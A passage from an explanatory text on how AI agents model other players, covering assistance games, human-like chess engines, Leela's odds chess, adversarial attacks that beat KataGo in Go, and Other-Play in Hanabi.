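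As the proof predicts, the literal robot did better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who weren't. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot even with the teachers. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers, so real people must teach differently from the model. The teacher model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. So people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

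Milli and Dragan also tried a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. It predicted the teachers' actions much better but didn't improve the robot's guesses about the rules. To infer a goal, a robot needs the right ratio between an action's probabilities under different goals. Suppose people take a certain route 2% of the time if grass is allowed and 1% if it isn't. A robot whose model puts these at 20% and 10% can still draw the right conclusion from seeing the route, because the ratio is correct, even though the model predicts badly. If the model puts both at 2%, it predicts well, but the robot can't infer from the route whether grass is allowed.

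In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) use a block-building game to defend the pedagogic robot. Two blocks are already in place. The person adds one, and then the robot adds one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side, but someone who wants the tall one can start at the side or on top.

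If the person starts at the side, a literal robot raises its probability for the wide shape from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. Starting on top also leads to the tall shape, so the person cannot get the wide one. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have made this clear by starting on top, so it takes a start at the side to mean the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

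That works only if people follow the same reasoning. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and people who aren't teaching choose at random when either start would do. The rules of the game then imply these rates of building the wrong shape:

| | Person teaches | Person doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pedagogic robot | 0% | 40% |

The pedagogic robot makes fewer mistakes if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise that it also gives people more control, because anyone who knows the signal can get either shape. But their result covers games in which people lose nothing by signalling, unlike the staples game, and they tested it only in simulation.

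### An assistant for building houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger assistance game with real people. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The players share a score, which goes up by one point for each correct block change and down by one for each wrong change.

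Ordinary reinforcement learning produced assistants that built almost nothing, because early in training most of their guesses were wrong and lost them points. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore extended AlphaZero. Their network predicts the hidden blueprint and the person's next action, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The assistant doesn't use its own policy to predict the person.

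It still needs someone to practise with, so Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of people. Two learned to build houses as well as possible by reinforcement learning, which makes them the closest to assuming that a person acts as a trained program would in the same seat. The other six used recordings of 18 building sessions with five people. Three simply imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the models with people building alone:

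| Model of the person | Cross-entropy with people's actions | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The two models trained by reinforcement learning built faster than people and predicted people's actions very badly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with those two models did worst, and the assistants trained with models that used imitation and planning did best. One of the best assistants built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179.

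Laidlaw and colleagues then tested this assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On average, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant removed the others. But the participants didn't try an assistant trained with either of the reinforcement-learning models, so the evidence that those models produce worse assistants comes only from simulation.

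## What if the other player is much weaker?

A chess engine can model its opponent by searching for the best move from the opponent's side. But it searches with superhuman skill, so it may find a reply that a human opponent would miss.

### How often do engines and people choose the same move?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured this with games from the chess website Lichess. Every player has a rating that goes up with wins and down with losses. The average was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000. For each 100-point band from 1100 to 1900, the researchers took 10,000 games, left out the opening moves and any moves made with under 30 seconds left, and had each program predict the remaining moves.

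They tested Stockfish with various limits on how far it could look ahead. They also tested several versions of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that learns from self-play, as AlphaZero did. Finally, they built Maia, which has a similar network to Leela's but learned from human games. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games in a single rating band.

| Program | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
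|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, very early in training | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

A player usually has 20 or more legal moves, so Leela did far better than random guessing, unlike the self-play cooks in Overcooked. This is partly because many chess moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. All the programs were more accurate when one move was much better than the rest and tended to be less accurate when the person played badly. An engine that predicts the best move it can find will be wrong about nearly every blunder, and blunders often decide games against weaker players.

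Weakening a chess engine didn't make it a better model of weak players. Even for players rated 1100, the most accurate versions of Stockfish were generally the strongest ones. One mid-strength version of Leela predicted 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each version of Maia was most accurate near the rating of the players whose games it had learned from, and letting it look ahead reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. So weak players make different mistakes from an engine with less time to search, and a program can learn those mistakes from the players' games.

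*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a single network that predicts human moves using both players' ratings and the last few positions. On 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, it predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best. No program can get close to 100%, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

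An engine's calculations do help predict the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves that a person might play, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network adjusts their probabilities. For players rated above 3000 on Lichess, this increased accuracy from 61.1% to 68.4%. It helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. Carlson first had to remove accounts belonging to programs or suspected cheats, so that the engine would not partly be predicting other engines. Those accounts had made at least three quarters of the moves at that level.

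The combined program improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for few of those games, so this isn't a fair test of whether calculation helps at that level. In the same experiment in Go, which gives a better comparison, adding search reduced the prediction error by about 2% for professionals and made no clear difference for strong amateurs. In chess, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that a light search that stays close to Maia's predictions helps slightly even for players rated 1100, and more for those rated 1900.

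### Playing without a queen

A wrong prediction makes little difference in an ordinary game, because the engine will win anyway. It matters much more in odds chess, where the engine starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen and can win only if the person makes mistakes.

Suppose the engine is a queen down and has two possible moves. It can swap rooks, which leaves a simple position that its opponent will certainly win. Or it can attack the king, after which the opponent has one winning reply and loses with any other.

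| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Swap rooks | Any sensible move | 0 |
| Attack the king | The one correct move | 0 |
| Attack the king | Any other move | 1 |

An engine that assumes perfect replies forecasts a score of 0 for both attacking and swapping rooks, so it doesn't favor the attack. But if the person finds the correct reply only 70% of the time, attacking earns 0.3 points on average and swapping rooks earns nothing. By the minimax theorem, 0 is a correct floor for both moves, but it doesn't show which one will score more against a weaker player.

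A real engine's estimates wouldn't be exactly equal, but the differences would mostly reflect how well each move holds up against strong play, not how hard the correct reply is for a person to find. The engine might even rate swapping rooks higher.

### Three changes to the imagined opponent

The volunteers who develop Leela began with a setting called contempt, which Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes. The user enters a rating for Leela and the number of points by which it exceeds the opponent's. Leela then adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw or loss to suit that gap. For games without a knight, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and an advantage of 250 points. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that advantage should score

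$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-250/400}} \approx 0.81$$

points per game from a normal starting position.

Contempt makes Leela more likely to keep a difficult game going, but it doesn't change the probabilities the network gives to the opponent's moves. It also worked poorly with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and neglected the weaknesses their absence caused. This was probably because it had learned from games in which both sides started with all their pieces.

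The developers next trained networks specially for odds chess, as Kaufman and Mcgowan explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread from December 2025. In training, Leela always plays White with a piece missing, and a network that imitates people always plays Black. The new network therefore learns to play White like an engine and Black like a person, so it no longer uses Leela's own policy as a model of the opponent. When Leela gives odds as Black, the program has to swap the colours before it consults the network.

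This took between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network, because the developers started from a network that already played well. Some of the human-like opponents were versions of Maia.

An ordinary search can still undo this work, because the longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, even if the network gives them low probabilities. Suppose the opponent can make a natural capture that loses or a quiet retreat that wins. After ten visits to this position, the search has tried the capture seven times and the retreat three times. Because the retreat scores better for the opponent, the search tries it more and more often, until the whole line looks lost for the engine.

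Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, prevents this by freezing the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. In the example, the search would go on trying the capture 70% of the time and the retreat 30%, however bad the capture turned out to be. Meanwhile, it would keep improving the engine's own moves. Joshi compared the two kinds of search in games without a queen against a fixed opponent:

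| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, thinking for longer eventually made the engine play worse, because it improved the imagined opponent's moves as well as the engine's own. When the opponent's replies were frozen, the extra thinking improved only the engine's moves. Leela's odds programs adopted this search in February 2025 and gained about 150 rating points against people online.

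### Results against titled players

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of two early matches against grandmasters, who hold chess's highest title. David Navara played the version that relied on contempt, and Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, played one with a specially trained network. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, adds an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman. Blass and Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, cover games against Joel Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. Leela started every game without a knight. The times below are each player's starting time plus the extra time per move.

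| Date | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Autumn 2024 | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Leela scored 30% against Navara and 68% against Liang. There were few games and the opponents were different, so comparing the scores gives only a rough measure of what the new network added. But Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on home computers, also describes the trained networks as much stronger than contempt alone.

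The handicaps have since grown. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 to Leela at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, though Leela played without a rook. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat a version that starts without its queen against an opponent missing a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that this version scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them at 3 minutes with no extra time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong lost overall on the first day but eventually won the prize with a score of 20–14 at that speed. Nobody else scored even half the points.

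People do much better with more time. In an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela, without a rook, moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares this with earlier games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds:

| Leela without a rook | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
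| Fast games against top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Slow games in Jerusalem | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Leela scored about the same in both, although the players in Jerusalem were rated about 550 points lower on average. So the right model of an opponent depends on how long they have to think as well as how good they are.

### What if the engine assumes the wrong strength?

In Jerusalem, Leela still overestimated some of the players. Kaufman explains that Leela assumes an opponent good enough to score 50% despite the handicap. If the opening goes well for the person, Leela's expected score from playing on falls below half a point, so it often lets the person force a draw by repeating moves.

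Suppose Leela estimates that playing on is worth 0.45 points. A draw is worth 0.5, so it allows a draw by repetition. If the person is weak enough that Leela would score 0.75 on average by playing on, the draw loses it a quarter of a point. Kaufman says that weaker players accept these draws while stronger ones play on, and uses this to explain why Leela's results in Jerusalem corresponded to a rating of 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall.

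The scores from that event don't show this clearly. Titled players drew 5 of their 17 games, and the others drew 3 of 14. That difference could easily be due to chance. But participants in the 2026 challenge also found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually allow a repetition when it was still far behind.

Leela could instead base its assumption on each opponent's rating, as Maia-3 does when it predicts moves. But an ordinary rating may be a poor guide to how well someone plays with a large advantage. Xiong found that earlier practice against Leela without its queen had helped, and Blass doubts that the best players at normal chess are also the best at very fast games with huge odds. Kaufman also suspects that ratings lagged behind real strength for the many players in Jerusalem aged 12 to 23.

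The opposite mistake is to expect too little of a strong opponent. Suppose the engine can set a trap that wins if the opponent misses the correct reply and loses if they find it. If they find it with probability $q$, the trap earns $1-q$ on average. If a safe move earns $s$, the engine should set the trap only when

$$1 - q > s.$$

| Engine's average score | Weak opponent, $q = 0.3$ | Strong opponent, $q = 0.9$ |
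|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Safe move in a lost position | 0 | 0 |
| Safe move in a level position | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a lost position, the trap is the better choice against both opponents, so underrating the strong one doesn't lower the engine's score. In a level position, an engine that mistakes the strong opponent for the weak one sets the trap and scores 0.1 instead of 0.5. If it mistakes the weak opponent for the strong one, it plays safe and scores 0.5 instead of 0.7. An engine that starts a queen down can therefore play as if its opponent will make mistakes at first, but it needs to become more careful as it catches up.

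Joshi gives an example of this mistake from a game Leela played against itself, with the opponent's replies frozen after only five visits. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the position was level at 0, and a rook move would have kept it that way. Leela pushed a pawn instead, because at first glance the result also looked level. A deeper search put it at −0.82. With ordinary search and the most careful choice of moves, games between two copies of Leela produced about one win for every 20 draws. With the five-visit limit, there were roughly as many wins as draws, because both sides took risks that their opponent could punish.

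The developers have since made two changes that reduce this risk. Leela now splits its search between frozen replies and ordinary ones, which prevents most of the blunders caused by modeling the opponent as too weak. It also searches more positions once it is no longer objectively losing.

In the December 2025 thread, Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains that even with this compromise, a search that runs long enough finds the answers to its own traps and stops setting them. Mcgowan suggests having a human-like network run its own small search whenever it is the opponent's turn, without access to the results of Leela's search. The idea comes from Wang and colleagues' attack on Go engines.

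## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to opponents that amateurs can beat?

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although most amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker wins by steering KataGo into a kind of position that rarely comes up in self-play and that KataGo misjudges.

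### A robot that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which one humanoid robot runs for a finish line and another tries to block it. Both had learned through self-play against older versions of their opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker solely to beat it.

As in self-play, the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but the other player follows the policy of the victim, here the runner, instead of the attacker's own. The attacker doesn't need to know that policy, because it can learn by playing against the victim.

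The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, after less than 3% as much training as the runner.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner by always showing the blocker in a typical starting position.

| Blocker's wins | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
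|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Without this information, the runner did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the attacker. So the attacker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so behaving unusually wasn't enough to beat the runner. The attacker must have found particular postures that disrupted it. The attacker had mixed results in a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses. It knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others it did worse than ordinary opponents did.

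Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against the attacker, which reduced the attacker's wins from 87% to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new attacker that won at least as often as the first. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

These robots were clumsy compared with people, so a more capable program might not have had such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo to test this because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack.

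### Whose replies does the search imagine?

KataGo chooses its moves much as AlphaZero does, by using a neural network to guide a search through imagined continuations. When it is the opponent's turn in one of these continuations, the search follows the reply $c$ that minimises

$$\bar V(c) - \alpha\, \pi_K(c \mid x)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $x$ is the current position and $\bar V(c)$ is KataGo's average estimate of its own prospects after the reply $c$, which the opponent wants to be low. KataGo's network gives this reply probability $\pi_K(c \mid x)$, and $N$ counts the positions the search has already examined from a given point onwards. $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours probable replies that it has seldom tried. Both $\bar V$ and $\pi_K$ come from KataGo's own network, so the imagined opponent uses KataGo's estimates of which moves are worth trying and who is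 winning.

The attacker uses a similar rule for its own moves. For the victim's replies, it simply draws a move from the victim's network:

$$c \sim \pi_K(\cdot \mid x).$$

Suppose the attacker considers a plan that fails only if KataGo plays one particular reply, to which KataGo's network gives a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would find that this reply is best and concentrate on it until the plan looked bad. The attacker's search follows that reply only 2% of the time, so the plan still looks excellent. This search treats replies much like the frozen replies in odds chess, except that it uses the actual opponent's network.

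The attacker can enter any position and see which moves the network suggests, but it can't read the network's internal settings. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has the same access.

The attacker's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength. Wang and colleagues also built a much slower version that runs KataGo's full search at every imagined turn. When KataGo examined just eight positions per move, their first attacker won 88% of games with this exact model and 15% with the simpler one.

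The attacker started with a random network and had almost no chance against a strong KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version. They switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough, and later also increased KataGo's search. The attacker learned only from its own turns because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

### Winning by passing

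In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

The first attacker took a small corner of the board and scattered a few stones through the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured those stones, but passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody, so KataGo got no points for most of its territory and lost.

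This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, a version roughly as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the attacker took about 20 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo made a real mistake under the rules used in the test. It had trained under those rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for passing as people do. Go players may still object that its opponent didn't really win, because players normally agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting, and by that standard KataGo had won easily. We can learn little from the mistake about KataGo's understanding of the rest of the game.

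The mistake was also easy to prevent. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves to make, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker against the patched program, and this attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The second attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually has plenty of time to rescue the ring, but it doesn't treat the danger as urgent. The attacker eventually fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole ring.

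For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won by 106 to 138 points on a board with 361 intersections.

Thinking for longer helped KataGo only a little. The table gives its visits, the positions it examined per move. The attacker used 600 in every row:

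| KataGo's visits | Extra rule about passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but its exploitability is at least about 47 percentage points, higher than DORA's in Diplomacy. With ten million visits, it would need more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

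The attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, far more than the passing trick. Yet novices could beat the attacker when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month. It also gained nothing from examining more than 600 positions per move, which suggests that it doesn't beat KataGo by calculating further ahead.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best people, and amateurs beat the attacker. A single strength rating can't describe these results, because it would have to rank the attacker both above and below the amateurs. Self-play doesn't reveal the problem, since KataGo can keep improving against its own copies while remaining just as easy to attack.

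Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player who loses to novices would have almost no chance of beating either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted replies as if it were playing KataGo.

People can use the method more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the ring without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

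### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings of stones.

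The developers kept adding positions as players found new variations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

In the first of these, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. It learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when it used enough search.

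For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues built a new program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Most layers in KataGo's network combine information from neighbouring points, so a large ring might be hard for it to recognise, whereas a transformer can compare distant points directly. The new program learned through self-play and won two of its three games against professionals.

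They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
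| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, though some made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, but it won almost no games when the victim searched more. The ninth attacker worked even against a long search, but its training took 26% of the victim's training compute. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the project, the ring attack on the December 2023 version also became less effective as the victim searched more, winning only 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

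The nine rounds also show why it is hard to defend against every version of the attack. Each new attacker used a slightly different ring, or a different group of stones inside it. People can defend against all these versions in much the same way. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained against but kept making mistakes with new ones. Finding the new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many variations it could practise against.

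The gift attack exploits a different mistake, in which KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones because KataGo could normally capture one in return. But the attacker has arranged the board so that the return capture would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had looked lost survives.

KataGo's developer writes in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that this rule almost never affects the best move. Similar arrangements of stones are common in ordinary games and usually harmless. When the developer changed the rule setting in the attacked positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had not learned that the rule mattered there. The mistake involves only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than the mistake involving the ring.

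### How does KataGo stand in 2026?

David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He credits the examples added by hand, but considers the underlying problem "still unsolved" because there are too many possible variations to cover this way.

KataGo has also begun switching to transformer networks. Its developers released the first official version that supports them in July 2026 and started using them for self-play in August. By the autumn, the highest-rated network was a transformer. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than the old ones, but their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings don't measure resistance to a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, though it was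 also a much weaker player. Someone would have to train an attacker against the new networks to find out whether they are less vulnerable.

### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents like itself is under little pressure to explore unfamiliar strategies. Suppose, for example, that one copy of KataGo has built a ring that its opponent, another copy, could capture, but the network they both use rates the ring as safe. The second copy therefore plays elsewhere instead of surrounding it. The ring survives, so the result of the game doesn't correct the network's mistake.

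Random moves in self-play could expose the mistake by accident, but capturing a ring takes many good moves. If it took ten, and each had a 5% chance of being played, the whole sequence would occur about once in ten trillion attempts. KataGo's public training run had produced about 106 million games by autumn 2026. The real odds are different, and Wu thinks rings do sometimes appear in training, but too rarely for the network to learn them well.

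Wu also points to a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it, which is usually the case when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But when a group loops back on itself, eyes that fail this test can be real. A network that has learned something like this test will misjudge these groups. People make the same mistake at first, but generally understand the exception once someone explains it.

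Network design could also be responsible, since the first programs that lost to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The network's internal signals differed strongly in only a few places, and training on ring positions changed those same places. This suggests where in the network the problem arises, but it doesn't show whether the design or the training caused it.

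Convolution can't be the only cause, because the transformer lost too, but the network's design still seems to matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played Wang and colleagues' attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The convolutional network lost 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and retrained attackers have beaten every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried.

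This experiment also weakens the case against self-play. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games. Strong players probably rarely build such rings either, so a network that copied their games wouldn't learn much about rings. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the games started with the ring already in place and neither program was as strong as KataGo. But it suggests the main problem is a lack of relevant examples, and self-play is only one possible cause of that.

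Go's size makes this worse. No program can learn all of the game's roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions separately, so some weaknesses are inevitable. But size alone doesn't explain why one of them is simple enough for an amateur to understand. A person who has seen a few rings can recognise others, while KataGo needed many examples and still failed on new variations.

The most likely explanation is a combination of these causes, in which self-play leaves rings out of the training games because neither copy tries to exploit them, and the network doesn't generalise well enough to make up for their absence. KataGo was still vulnerable after the nine rounds of training against attackers unlike itself, which supports the second part. But those attackers all used rings and each had developed from the one before, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against a wider range of opponents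 would work better. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a varied population of strategies, or using the methods behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, but they didn't test either in Go.

### What about ordinary human opponents?

These attacks show how badly KataGo can do against an opponent designed to beat it, not how it does against people who are trying to play well. The attacker could query KataGo's network without limit and train against a fixed copy that didn't learn from its losses. People had been playing against KataGo and studying its moves since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used either weakness before. Someone playing an ordinary game is therefore unlikely to find the ring by chance.

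A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of how a very strong player does without it. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, a Korean newspaper article. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns.

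Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, then won by 4.5 points after a difficult middle game. 羊城晚报 attributes the win to careful calculation and a steady defence of the initial lead, and adds that strong players generally have to avoid fights with KataGo to keep such a lead.

That is almost the opposite of Pelrine's approach, which depends on starting a fight that KataGo misjudges. The best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo by ordinary means, while Pelrine beat it with the ring after giving it a nine-stone advantage. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they involved different versions of KataGo and different time limits.

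## Can an agent be prepared for people without data from people?

Several agents trained only with other programs now score well with people in Overcooked, and people like playing with them. Hanabi is harder, because a player has to work out what a partner's hints mean. The most promising Hanabi agents learned from conventions that people had written down, but so far researchers have tested those agents only with other programs.

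Recordings of people are expensive to collect, and recordings from one kitchen may not help much in another. Most of the methods below therefore start from self-play and change either the partner the agent practises with or the game they play.

### Other-Play: shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices. In their Hanabi version, the program shuffles the names of the five colours separately for each copy of the agent before every training game, so a card that looks blue to one copy may look red to the other. A private code such as "blue means play your second card" then stops working, because a hint sent as blue is equally likely to arrive as any of the five colours.

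In general, let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the score of two copies that share all their habits. Other-Play maximises the average score with a copy whose labels have been shuffled:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

In the lever game, Other-Play favours the 0.9 lever, because no relabelling can turn it into another lever. But Other-Play can't help the cooks in the ring if they choose a direction only once, because whichever way the agent walks, a relabelled copy walks the same way only half the time.

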